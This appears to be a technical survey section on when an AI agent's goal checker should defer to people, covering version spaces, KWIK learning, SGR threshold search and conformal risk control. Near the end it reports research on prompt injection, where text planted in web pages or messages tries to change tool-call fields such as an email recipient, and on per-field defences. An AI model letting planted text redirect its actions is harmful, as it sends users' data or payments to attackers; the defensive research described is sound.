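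Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, explains the difference with a quantity called the star number. It is the size of the largest set of outcomes for which, starting from one reading, the verdict on any single outcome can be reversed by switching to another reading that agrees on the rest of the set. Whatever the distribution, the disagreement region is at most a constant times (star number + ln(1/δ))/n. The star number is 2 for age limits, however many there are, and can be as high as |H| − 1 for unrelated exceptions. Somebody who writes a list of readings can therefore include many fine gradations of one requirement with less risk of a large disagreement region than if they included many separate requirements.

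If there are infinitely many plausible readings, the agent may have to defer on every new case. For example, a linear classifier accepts an outcome when a weighted sum of the outcome's numerical features passes a limit, and there are infinitely many possible weights. El-Yaniv and Wiener placed the cases on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with a straight line between them separating the satisfied cases from the failed ones. The lines that fit all the labels agree only inside the polygon spanned by the labelled points on each arc. A new point on an arc lies just outside its polygon, so at least one of these lines puts it on the wrong side. Coverage is therefore zero, no matter how many cases people label.

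Less awkward distributions give better results. If the cases form a fixed number of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound on the deferred share shrinks in proportion to

(ln n)^(d²) / (n · δ^((d+3)/2))

where d is the number of features. The bound shows that coverage eventually approaches 100%, but it is no help in planning a calibration set. With two features, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1 in front, the expression falls below 1 only at about 250 million labels. The actual deferred share may be much smaller than the bound.

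A checker can apply CSS with two tests per outcome, even when there are infinitely many readings. It adds the new outcome to the labelled cases as "satisfied" and tests whether any reading fits the enlarged set, then repeats the test with the label "not satisfied". If both tests succeed, it defers. If only one does, it returns the label used in that test. For linear classifiers, each test checks whether a flat boundary can separate the two groups of points, and fast algorithms exist for that.

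Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, applied the idea to language. Their system translates sentences into formal expressions and answers only if every model that fits the training data gives the same translation. They proved that comparing two of these models is enough to check whether infinitely many agree. Every translation the system gives is correct if the family of models contains a correct one.

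### When no reading fits every label

A wrong label contradicts the true reading, so CSS permanently eliminates that reading. If one label in 1,000 is wrong at random, the true reading has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 labels. The audits of benchmark scripts described earlier found error rates many times higher. The true rule may also be missing from the list. This is the agnostic case in learning theory, and it requires a strategy that tolerates some disagreement with the labels.

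*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) gives a rule for when to defer, which later papers call the low-error selective strategy (LESS). The rule finds the reading of the goal that contradicts the fewest labels, keeps it along with all readings whose error rate on the labels is within a margin of its own, and answers only where all the kept readings agree.

The margin must be wide enough to keep the best reading, the one with the lowest true error rate, on the list. Let s be the most by which any reading's error rate on the labels is likely to differ from its true error rate. Sampling error could make the front-runner's error rate look s too low and the best reading's look s too high, so the margin must be 2s. For 20 readings, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives s = 5.8 percentage points. The checker must then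 keep any reading that contradicts up to 115 more labels than the front-runner does.

*The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a general formula for the margin that also covers infinite lists of readings. The margin depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the readings can label in every possible combination. For 20 readings, this is at most 4. With a VC dimension of 4, 1,000 labels and the same δ, the formula gives a margin of just over 100 percentage points, so the checker would not strike out any readings. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 740,000 labels.

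LESS also gives a weaker guarantee than CSS. With high probability, its every verdict matches that of the best reading on the list. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv call such a classifier pointwise-competitive. But the best reading may be wrong. If it errs on 3% of all cases, and the checker decides half of all cases, including every one of those errors, then selective risk is 6%.

The guarantee is weakest when every reading omits the same requirement. Suppose the user with the untidy folder needs links from other documents to keep working, but none of the 20 readings includes this requirement. If the agent breaks the links while sorting the files, and the result satisfies all 20 readings, the checker will accept it.

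How often LESS defers depends on how much ground the nearly equal readings cover between them. The disagreement coefficient, due to Hanneke, measures this. Take a reading h and let B(h, ρ) be all the readings that differ from h on at most a share ρ of cases. Let ΔB(h, ρ) be the share of cases on which any two members of that group differ. Then

θ = sup ΔB(h, ρ)/ρ

where the supremum, the least upper bound, is over all ρ above some small floor. For the age limits, the readings within ρ of h have limits slightly higher or slightly lower than h's. They disagree on at most 2ρ of the cases, so θ = 2. Now suppose that each of 50 unusual events occurs in its own 0.1% of outcomes, that h ignores all of them, and that each of 50 other readings objects to one. Every reading is within 0.1% of h, but together they disagree on 5% of cases, so θ = 50.

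If the best reading errs on 3% of cases, another reading may err on a different 3%, so the two differ on 6%. Their error rates are equal, so no number of labels will show that one is better. Taken together, all the readings that tie with the best one can disagree on up to 12% of cases when θ = 2, and on up to 60% when θ = 10.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's improved version, ILESS, uses a margin that shrinks faster when the best reading is nearly perfect, and it doesn't need the earlier analysis's assumptions about noise. If θ grows slowly enough, ILESS's deferral rate is roughly the best reading's error rate times logarithmic factors, plus a term that falls as 1/n. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv also proved that a fast-falling deferral rate goes together with large label savings in active learning. So a checker that often has to defer will also need many labels to improve.

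Running LESS exactly can take a lot of computation, even for linear classifiers. To test an outcome, the checker must search the readings that give the opposite verdict on it for the one that contradicts the fewest labels, then see whether that reading falls within the margin. Wiener and El-Yaniv approximate this search with support vector machines, a standard family of linear methods. In their experiments, and in those of *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, the approximation consistently beat deferring the cases closest to the classifier's boundary. But an approximate search can miss a reading that gives the opposite verdict, so the guarantee doesn't cover the approximation.

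### Learning from each deferral

When a checker defers, a person answers, and the answer is a new label. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, built their framework, KWIK, around this. An adversary picks the true reading from H and chooses every case, in any order. In each round the learner either gives a verdict or says "I don't know", and only after an "I don't know" does it see the true label. A single wrong verdict counts as failure, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a bound fixed in advance. (The full framework also allows a small tolerance in numerical answers and a probability δ of failure.)

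CSS with updating meets these conditions when the list is finite and the labels have no noise. The learner asks only when two surviving readings disagree, so every answer eliminates at least one of them. At least one reading always survives, so the learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever another, the peacemaker, is absent. Ten patrons make 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner can predict fights without error after at most 89 questions, even though 1,024 different groups could turn up.

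For one user's wishes, this bound is more helpful than the coverage bound, which gives no guarantee for 20 readings until there are 17 labels. An agent that starts with 20 readings of "tidy" will ask this user at most 19 questions about them in total. The bound holds for any sequence of cases, even if the agent's own behaviour affects which cases come next.

Allowing any sequence of cases can make easy lists hard. With random cases, the 1,000 age limits soon caused almost no deferrals, but an adversary can arrange the cases so that each answer eliminates only one limit, which forces the agent to ask 999 questions.

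Deferring works even worse when the goal is a list of requirements. Suppose an outcome satisfies the user if it meets every requirement in some unknown subset of v possible ones. A learner that may make mistakes can reject whenever it is unsure, and will be wrong at most v + 1 times. A KWIK learner, which must defer rather than risk a mistake, may need a number of questions that grows as 2^(v/2), as Li and colleagues point out. For 40 possible requirements, that is about a million questions. This is partly because "not satisfied" doesn't identify the requirement that failed. If the user also names a failed requirement, each question settles at least one requirement, and 40 questions are enough. Operators should therefore ask users to give a reason when they reject an outcome.

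Allowing a few mistakes also reduces the number of questions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, start with a learner that may make one mistake. The learner counts how many of the remaining readings would accept the outcome and how many would reject it. If the smaller group has at least √|H| readings, the learner asks, and the answer eliminates at least that many. Otherwise, it goes with the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than √|H| readings remain, and the learner can finish without further mistakes. It asks at most 2√|H| questions in total. When k mistakes are allowed, the method needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) questions.

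Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) sharpened these figures in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*. If a learner may make k mistakes, the total number of its mistakes and questions is at most the largest t for which C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|, where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. For age limits, an adversary can force exactly this number. The table applies the bound to 1,000 readings, with the usual losses of 20 for a mistake and 1 for a question.

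| Mistakes allowed | Mistakes and questions together, at most | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1 | 44 | 63 |
| 2 | 18 | 56 |
| 3 | 12 | 69 |

With these losses, allowing two mistakes gives the lowest worst-case loss, and allowing none is a poor choice. But Sayedi and colleagues assume that the learner finds out the true label after every verdict, including the wrong ones. A checker that accepts an unsaved report may never learn that it was wrong. It then keeps the wrong readings and can repeat the mistake indefinitely. KWIK avoids this problem because it needs labels only for the cases the learner asks about.

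All these bounds assume that the true rule is on the list. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that without this assumption, the number of questions can be unbounded. Suppose the list has only one reading, and the truth differs from it on at most one outcome, which could be any of infinitely many. A learner allowed no mistakes can never rule out that the next new outcome is the exception, so an adversary can make it ask forever. In general, if there may be up to l exceptions, a learner allowed fewer than l mistakes has no finite bound on its questions. If it is allowed k ≥ l mistakes, a finite list H again has a finite bound, e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l)). For 20 readings and one possible exception, the learner makes at most 108 mistakes and questions if it is allowed one mistake, and at most 36 if it is allowed two.

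Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allow the best candidate to be slightly wrong everywhere and relax the accuracy requirement accordingly. They find that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even on simple problems.

Disagreement among users also means the learner must ask more questions. If informed people give different verdicts on the same kind of outcome, the learner can at best estimate what share of them would approve. Li and colleagues' bound for this estimate is (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) questions, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. Estimating the share to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 738 questions for a single kind of outcome.

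### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

Some mistakes are worse than others because they can't be undone. If an agent permanently deletes the only copy of a file, learning from the mistake won't bring the file back. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help a limited number of times. The agent's payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it aims to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the overall probability of avoiding catastrophe.

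The product of the per-task safety probabilities is a demanding objective. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each task has only a 61% chance of staying safe through 500 tasks. A cap on selective risk allows a small fixed error rate, so it is not enough over a long period.

Plaut and colleagues first proved that, in general, an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that an ordinary online learner could learn if catastrophes were impossible. For such classes, their algorithm's total shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero as the number of rounds grows. This guarantee on the total shortfall is much stronger than a falling average per round.

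The follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), describes the basic mechanism. The agent acts on what it has learned when the current situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise it asks a mentor. It never observes its rewards directly, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback. This setup is a better fit than the trade-off between mistakes and questions for a checker whose false acceptances go unnoticed.

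Closeness is hard to measure for written instructions. "Delete the duplicates" and "list the duplicates" differ by one word, but a user's approval of the first is little evidence of what they want from the second. If a distance measure counted the two as close, the agent would act in cases where it should ask.

### Is the true reading ever on the list?

An operator could guarantee realizability by listing every conceivable rule, but the checker would then defer every new outcome. For any outcome nobody has labelled, the list would contain one rule that fits all the labels and accepts the outcome, and another that fits them and rejects it. CSS can decide unfamiliar cases only if some rules are left off the list, and the true rule might be one of them.

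A complete list of plausible readings seems achievable for narrow questions. The number of policies on deleting duplicates or overwriting originals is limited, and a careful person could write most of them down. Khani and colleagues' translations are also a favourable case, since a formal language limits what a sentence can mean. But for an instruction like "Make the summary clearer", it is doubtful that any list of manageable length contains the rule a particular reader would apply, or even that the reader applies a fixed rule.

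*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor and colleagues worked, is pessimistic about KWIK for similar reasons. The learner's hypotheses have to fit inside the learner, so the real world won't be among them, and KWIK works only for very simple hypothesis classes. The talk suggests a weaker condition, a "grain of truth". The learner's prior may be wrong, but it must give each rule at least 1/k of the probability that the correct prior gives it, for some fixed k. The learner can then rank the possible readings badly, but it can't leave out one that has a real chance of being true.

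The labels give some warning that the list of readings is incomplete. If they eliminate every reading, either the list never included the true rule or some labels are wrong. But the warning may come late. In the folder example, if the user's links still worked after the first few jobs, the user would have given no label that contradicts any surviving reading.

The obvious way to approximate a version space today is to sample readings from a language model, or to have several models judge the outcome separately. Suppose the operator samples 20 readings and discards those that contradict a label. If two of the remaining readings disagree about an outcome, the labels don't settle the question, and the checker has a sound reason to defer. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the sample is only part of the version space. A reading that appears in 1% of samples has an 82% chance of being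 absent from all 20, and the operator would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some readings may never appear, because models with similar training are likely to overlook the same things.

A directed search should find more disagreements than random sampling. As in the two-test version of CSS, the operator can ask the model for two readings that fit every label, one that rejects this outcome and one that accepts it. If the model produces both and both are plausible, the checker should defer. Plausibility matters because a fluent model can invent a rule to reject almost anything, such as one about the minute the agent saved the file. But once somebody judges which readings are plausible enough to count, the proof that unanimous verdicts are never wrong no longer applies.

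Sampled readings are therefore a good way to find questions worth asking, but they don't justify a promise of zero error. The operator can still treat their agreement as a confidence score and count how often unanimous verdicts are wrong on fresh labelled cases. That count is valid even if the true reading isn't among those sampled.

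## Setting a confidence threshold with a guaranteed error rate

An operator who defers every case without a unanimous verdict can estimate that rule's error rate by counting how often unanimous verdicts are wrong on fresh labelled cases. Usually, though, the operator can choose among many rules, one for each threshold on the confidence score, and wants the one that decides the most cases while keeping selective risk under a limit. The threshold that performs best on the labelled cases may do so partly by luck, and a guarantee has to account for that.

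### The exact binomial bound

Suppose first that the operator fixed the threshold in advance. The checker decides n of the labelled cases and gets k of them wrong. If its true selective risk were b, the probability of seeing k errors or fewer would be

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, k

The upper limit on selective risk is the value of b at which this sum equals δ. If the true error rate were any higher, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below δ. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, and Geifman and El-Yaniv stress that no tighter numerical bound is possible in this setting.

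When k is zero, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so n = ln δ / ln(1 − b). Certifying an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 decided cases without an error, and certifying 0.1% takes 2,995. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it doesn't account for how rare the errors are, and it would require 14,979 error-free cases for the 1% limit.

The table gives the number of decided cases needed when a few errors occur. The middle column is for the search method described below, which has to divide δ by ten when there are 1,000 labels.

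| Errors seen | 1% limit, fixed threshold | 1% limit, search over 1,000 labels | 0.1% limit, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 528 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 740 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 924 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | out of reach | 7,752 |

A checker with a true error rate of 0.5% would still usually fail such a test, because it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake. A test of 1,950 decided cases that allows 12 errors also certifies an error rate of at most 1%, and this checker would pass it about 80% of the time. The operator has to choose the test size beforehand, because adding cases until the checker passes would invalidate the bound.

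### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), searches for the threshold. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled cases, a target r* and a δ, and works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Use the score of the middle case as the threshold, so that the checker decides that case and every more confident one.
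3. Count the errors among the decided cases and compute the exact binomial bound, with δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ.
4. If the bound is below r*, try a lower threshold, halfway into the range that remains below. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

With 1,000 labels there are ten rounds, so at δ = 0.05 each bound may fail with probability 0.005. Suppose the target is 5% and the checker is the one from the running example, which makes 60 errors if it has to answer all 1,000 cases. The search might begin like this:

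| Round | Cases decided | Errors | Bound | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 8 | 3.7% | lower |
| 2 | 750 | 19 | 4.4% | lower |
| 3 | 875 | 33 | 5.8% | higher |
| 4 | 812 | 26 | 5.2% | higher |
| 5 | 781 | 22 | 4.7% | lower |

In the other five rounds, the search selects a threshold that decides between 781 and 812 cases. Dividing δ noticeably loosens the guarantee. With 24 errors in 800 decided cases, the limit on the error rate is 4.2% if the threshold is fixed in advance, but 4.9% in this search.

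SGR as published returns the last threshold it tried, even if that threshold narrowly missed the target. Keeping the last threshold that passed is safer. If the confidence score ranks cases badly, the returned bound can be far above r*, so an operator should always check the bound.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on image classifiers that are now more than a decade old, with δ = 0.001. For CIFAR-10, they used about 5,000 labelled images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. The risk-coverage figures given earlier come from these tests, with targets of 1% to 5%. ImageNet was harder, with about 25,000 images used for each step. At a 2% target, the older of two networks covered 23% of the images and the newer one 26% when only the network's best guess counted. Coverage rose to 54% and 59% when any of five guesses could be right.

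In all 38 published runs, the error rate on fresh test images was below the stated bound. But the stated bounds are tighter than the formula allows. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a bound of 0.99%, but its published rates imply about 31 errors among 3,911 decided images, which gives an exact bound of about 1.5% at the paper's δ. The 2% ImageNet guarantee with five guesses should likewise be about 2.3%. The 99.9% confidence attached to the stated bounds is therefore too high.

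### Thresholds chosen from the same labels

Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof also has a problem, because it treats the ten thresholds SGR tries as if they had been known from the start. It applies the binomial bound to each round and adds up the ten failure probabilities. But that bound applies to a threshold chosen without looking at the labels, and SGR uses the error count in each round to pick the next threshold. Depending on the labels, the search could end up at almost any of the 1,000 thresholds. The proof doesn't rule out that a lucky run of labels could both lead the search to a bad threshold and make its error rate look low.

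Dividing δ by 1,000 instead of ten would cover every threshold the search could reach, but certifying a 1% error rate would then require 986 error-free cases out of 1,000.

A smaller correction is enough if the operator lists the candidate thresholds in advance and the true selective risk never falls as the threshold is lowered. Call a threshold bad if its true risk exceeds r*, and acceptable otherwise. Once an acceptable threshold fails its test, the search only tries higher ones, which are also acceptable. So the search can pass a bad threshold for the first time only if every acceptable threshold before it passed and every bad one failed. Only one search path fits that description. It doesn't depend on the labels and contains at most one threshold per round, so dividing δ by the number of rounds is enough. However, the condition on risk can fail, because real risk–coverage curves sometimes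 rise at the confident end, where a few confident mistakes can raise the risk substantially.

Later papers often reuse the original argument. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) calls the set of candidate thresholds "data-dependent" and then adds up the failure probabilities in the same way. *When should we trust the annotation?* states the bound for a fixed threshold and applies it in each round of the search. *SIFT* (2026), on verifying the written reasoning of language models, instead uses a finite set of thresholds chosen beforehand and claims only an asymptotic guarantee, which becomes accurate as the number of labels grows.

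*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives two methods that avoid the problem. One divides δ among all the thresholds on a preset grid, and the operator may then choose any threshold that passes. The other picks a threshold on one set of labelled cases and certifies it on a separate set, using the whole of δ. With 1,000 labels split in half and 80% coverage, about 400 decided cases remain for the certificate, which is enough for a 1% error limit only if none of them is wrong.

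### Fixed-sequence testing

A better way to use all the labels is to test the thresholds in a fixed order. Before seeing any labels, the operator lists the thresholds from strictest to loosest. The operator then tests each in turn at the full δ, stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses this method for language-model judges because dividing δ among many thresholds may be too conservative.

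Suppose a more accurate checker has 1,000 labelled cases and a 1% target:

| Threshold | Cases decided | Errors | Bound at δ = 0.05 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 310 | 0 | 0.96% | pass |
| 0.97 | 480 | 1 | 0.98% | pass |
| 0.95 | 640 | 2 | 0.98% | pass |
| 0.90 | 760 | 3 | 1.02% | fail |
| 0.85 | 800 | 3 | 0.97% | not tested |

The operator uses 0.95 and gets 64% coverage. The last threshold would have passed, but using it would break the rule that makes the method valid. SGR would certify nothing on these labels, since it needs 528 decided cases with no errors, 740 with one, or 924 with two.

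The guarantee holds because the procedure can return a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds the target only if it passes the first such threshold on the list. Since the list was fixed in advance, the probability of this is at most δ.

The guarantee holds even if selective risk does not rise steadily as the threshold falls. The only possible harm is that the procedure stops early. A poorly chosen starting threshold can also make it stop early, because a threshold that decides fewer than 299 cases can never pass a 1% test. An operator can avoid this by looking at the confidence scores of other, unlabelled tasks and starting at a threshold that should decide enough cases.

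### Certifying false acceptances alone

A combined error rate can hide that a checker's errors are nearly all of one kind. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks. It rejected one of 55 valid plans and accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones, so its error rate was 39% overall but 84% on invalid plans. Of the plans it accepted, 41% were invalid.

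The operator can limit the share of acceptances that are false by applying the same tests to acceptances only. If a random sample of 299 acceptances contains no false ones, the operator can be 95% confident that at most 1% of acceptances are false. Nobody needs to label rejected or deferred outcomes if the threshold is fixed. If the operator is choosing from a preset list of thresholds, people label the outcomes accepted at the loosest one, which include those accepted at all the stricter ones.

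The operator can set a separate limit on false rejections by dividing δ between the two limits. With δ = 0.025 for each, a 1% limit on false acceptances requires 368 acceptances without an error, and a 5% limit on false rejections requires 72 rejections without an error.

A limit on the share of failed outcomes that the checker accepts is easier to prove because the denominator doesn't change with the threshold, so lowering the threshold can only add false acceptances. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to choose a threshold from the same labels at the full δ. The argument compares the chosen threshold with the one at which the true rate reaches the limit. If the chosen threshold is too loose, the stricter one has no more errors in the sample, so it would have passed too. The stricter threshold doesn't depend on the sample, so it passes with probability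 at most δ.

The operator then needs 299 failed outcomes, none of which the checker accepted. Collecting them means labelling about 840 tasks if 35.6% of tasks fail, as in the running example, or about 5,980 if 5% fail. Certifying how well the checker catches failures therefore takes more labels when the agent fails less often.

### Conformal risk control

SGR and fixed-sequence testing provide a guarantee for the operator's own threshold that holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. Conformal risk control provides a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected loss on the next case, with the expectation taken over both the calibration set and the new case.

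Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives the standard rule. Let the loss be 1 when the checker decides a case and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. With n labelled cases and a limit α, the rule chooses the lowest threshold for which

(errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the new case is an error. If the labeled cases contain no errors, a 1% limit requires 99 labels and a 0.1% limit 999, about a third as many as the binomial bound needs. These counts include deferred cases, because the rule limits generalized risk, not selective risk.

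A guarantee on the average risk still allows individual operators to exceed the limit. Suppose many operators each label 99 cases and set the lowest threshold that the rule allows for a 1% limit. Their true generalized risks can average exactly 1%, yet about 37% of operators would have a risk above 1%, and 14% would have one above 2%. More labels bring the risks closer together. With 999 labels each, about 46% of operators would still exceed 1%, but mostly by a small amount. A high-probability guarantee is more useful than an average one to an operator who runs one checker on one calibration set.

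The rule also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Generalized risk meets this condition, but selective risk can rise because a stricter threshold may remove correct verdicts and leave the errors in place. Angelopoulos notes that the standard rule can fail arbitrarily badly when the condition isn't met, and extends the guarantee to selective risk by adding a correction. The correction depends on stability, meaning how much the chosen threshold changes when one case is added or removed.

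In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a 10% error limit, the estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points. It raised accuracy among decided images from just under 90% to just over 90%. A correction of that size would use up more than half of a 1% limit. The correction is estimated by resampling the calibration set, and Angelopoulos does not prove that this estimate is reliable, leaving that to future work.

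Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, avoid the correction by making the decisions for a batch of new cases together. They prove one limit on the expected loss per incoming case, which suits an operator with a fixed error budget, and another on the expected error rate among the cases the system decides in each batch. Both limits hold exactly for any sample size if the cases are exchangeable.

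The per-batch average counts a batch with no decisions as having an error rate of zero. A checker that decides nothing in nine batches out of ten, and gets half its verdicts wrong in the tenth, has an average error rate of 5%. An operator should therefore also check the error rate over all decided cases.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) explains why deferral causes trouble for these methods. If the threshold is set from the calibration cases alone, the calibration cases that pass it are no longer exchangeable with a new case that passes it, because the new case had no influence on the threshold. One version of the paper's method recomputes the threshold for each new case, treating that case like the others, and its guarantee holds on average. The other version sets the thresholds once, and its guarantee holds for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. The two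 performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and on a set of retinal photographs, but the second is much easier to run and gives the stronger kind of guarantee.

### Prediction sets and a robot that asks

A system can also use conformal prediction to decide when to defer, though this doesn't directly limit selective risk. Conformal prediction produces a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and the system defers when the set doesn't contain exactly one answer.

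KnowNo (2023), a planner for robots, works this way. As Samani and Atkeson describe it, a language model proposes several next actions for an instruction and scores each by how likely it is to be correct. The designers calibrate a score threshold on example instructions with known correct actions. For a new instruction, the planner keeps every action that scores above the threshold. The robot carries out the action if only one remains, and otherwise asks the user to choose.

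Suppose there are 99 examples and the user will tolerate a 10% chance that the correct action is missing from the set. The threshold is then the tenth-lowest score the model gave to a correct action in those examples. If the instructions are exchangeable, the score of the correct action for a new instruction is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of falling below the threshold.

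The 90% is conformal coverage, the chance that the set contains the right answer. "Coverage" alone here means the share of instructions on which the robot acts without asking. A model with uninformative scores could keep several actions in the set every time. The robot would then always ask, so coverage would be zero even with conformal coverage of at least 90%.

Conformal coverage of 90% does not limit selective risk, the error rate among decided cases, to 10%. For a goal judgment, the conformal set can contain "satisfied", "not satisfied", both or neither, and the checker gives a verdict only when the set contains exactly one label. Suppose 500 of 1,000 tasks get both labels and the other 500 get one. At 90% coverage, 100 of the 1,000 sets omit the right answer. Sets with both labels always contain it, so all 100 mistakes fall on the 500 decided tasks, and selective risk is 20%.

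Selective risk can be as high as the permitted miss rate divided by coverage. An operator who wants selective risk of at most 1% at 60% coverage must therefore cap the miss rate at 0.6%. For KnowNo, the overall miss rate is a sensible target because the user's choice completes the task whenever the correct action is on the list. An operator who relies on a checker's unreviewed verdicts needs a limit on selective risk.

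| Method | What it limits | What the guarantee is taken over |
|---|---|---|
| SGR, fixed-sequence testing | Selective risk | True for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets |
| Standard conformal risk control | Generalized risk | Average over calibration sets and the next case |
| Bai and Jin's per-batch limit | Error rate among a batch's decided cases | Average over calibration sets and batches |
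| Conformal prediction sets | Chance that the set misses the right answer | Average over calibration sets and the next case |

### What an average over cases hides

Every method in the table limits the error rate averaged over the cases in use, so a rare kind of case can have a much higher error rate than the limit. Rahman and colleagues study this problem in tool calls, the structured commands through which agents act. A command to send an email has fields for the recipient, the body and any attachments. Text in a web page or a message may reasonably influence the body of the email, but an attacker who plants text there must not be able to change the recipient.

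If the average violation rate over all fields is at most α, and a role such as the recipient or payee accounts for a share p of those fields, the violation rate for that role can be as high as α/p. This happens when every violation falls on that role. In Rahman and colleagues' data, fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% limit on the average could allow violations in about 8% of them.

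Something close to the worst case occurred on InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks. The controller let through every attacked field of this type, even though the overall violation rate was 2.9%, well below the 10% limit on the average.

Their remedy is to give each role its own threshold and limit. On data from six language models, a high-risk field then leaked in 0% of attacked runs, compared with 6% under a single limit and 39.7% with no defence. But the remedy also blocked or altered 30.6% of harmless fields, nearly twice as many as the single limit. When a blocked field meant abandoning the task, 9.9% of tasks succeeded, compared with 27.4% under the single limit.

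Rare roles often have too few labels to support their own error limit. Fields for passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in a calibration set. Pooling all six models gave only about 91, enough to certify an error rate of about 3% but not 1%. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined credentials with other high-risk roles. A 1% limit then holds for the combined group, but the error rate for credentials alone could still be higher.

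The main limit caps violations as a share of all fields in a role, including those nobody attacked. In the benchmarks, attackers targeted 85% to 94% of destination fields, so the violation rate among all destination fields was close to the rate among attacked ones. If attackers targeted only 1% of fields in real use, a detector that missed every attack would still meet a 1% limit.

For goal judgments, the natural groups are kinds of task, such as deleting files, sending messages and editing documents. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% for each of five groups, with 95% confidence that all five limits hold, requires 459 error-free decided cases per group, or 2,295 in total. The cases must also be independent. Rahman and colleagues warn that several fields from one run may be correlated, which makes the sample look larger than it is, and suggest keeping one field per run. Ten tasks finished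 for one user in a single afternoon may be correlated in the same way.

### When no useful threshold can pass

Sometimes the checker makes too many errors for any method to meet the limit without heavy deferral. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out the minimum. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, and let p be coverage. The decided cases contribute at most αp errors per case, and the deferred ones at most 1 − p, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). If μ exceeds α, the system must therefore defer at least

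(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all cases, however good its confidence score and however many labels it has.

Kotte tested how often statistical bounds could certify a limit, using six open-weight language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight data sets. The tasks were finding names in text, answering questions, choosing among answers and extracting structured data. With limits of 20% or less and δ = 0.1, the best of three bounds certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and limit, while a Hoeffding bound certified 51. None of the certified combinations exceeded its limit on the test data in the main run.

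Most of the failures came from the models' high error rates. On one set of factual questions, the average error rate was 80%, so any valid method with a 10% limit had to defer at least 78% of the questions. Even with a 40% limit, only 13% of the question-answering combinations were certified. In structured data extraction, the average error rate was 3%, and nearly every combination passed.

Loose bounds explain part of the rest. When answers are either right or wrong, the exact binomial bound can certify a 10% limit on the error rate with 22 error-free cases at δ = 0.1, while Kotte's Hoeffding bound needs 150. Better models help more than tighter bounds do. Within one family, the average error rate fell from 49% at 3 billion parameters to 36% at 14 billion, and all six models are far weaker than the best ones available now.

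An operator can make this check before labelling a full calibration set, because it needs only a rough estimate of μ. The checker in the running example is wrong on 6% of cases when it answers them all, so to meet a 3% limit it must defer at least 3.1% of cases, but it defers 20%. More labels would not close that gap, because most of it comes from a confidence score that ranks many correct verdicts below wrong ones.

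## Choosing the confidence score for a language-model judge

A checker with a poor confidence score can still meet its error limit, but it has lower coverage because it abstains more often. The tests in the previous section count the errors among verdicts whose scores pass a threshold. That count is valid whatever the score measures, as long as nobody used the calibration labels to build the score.

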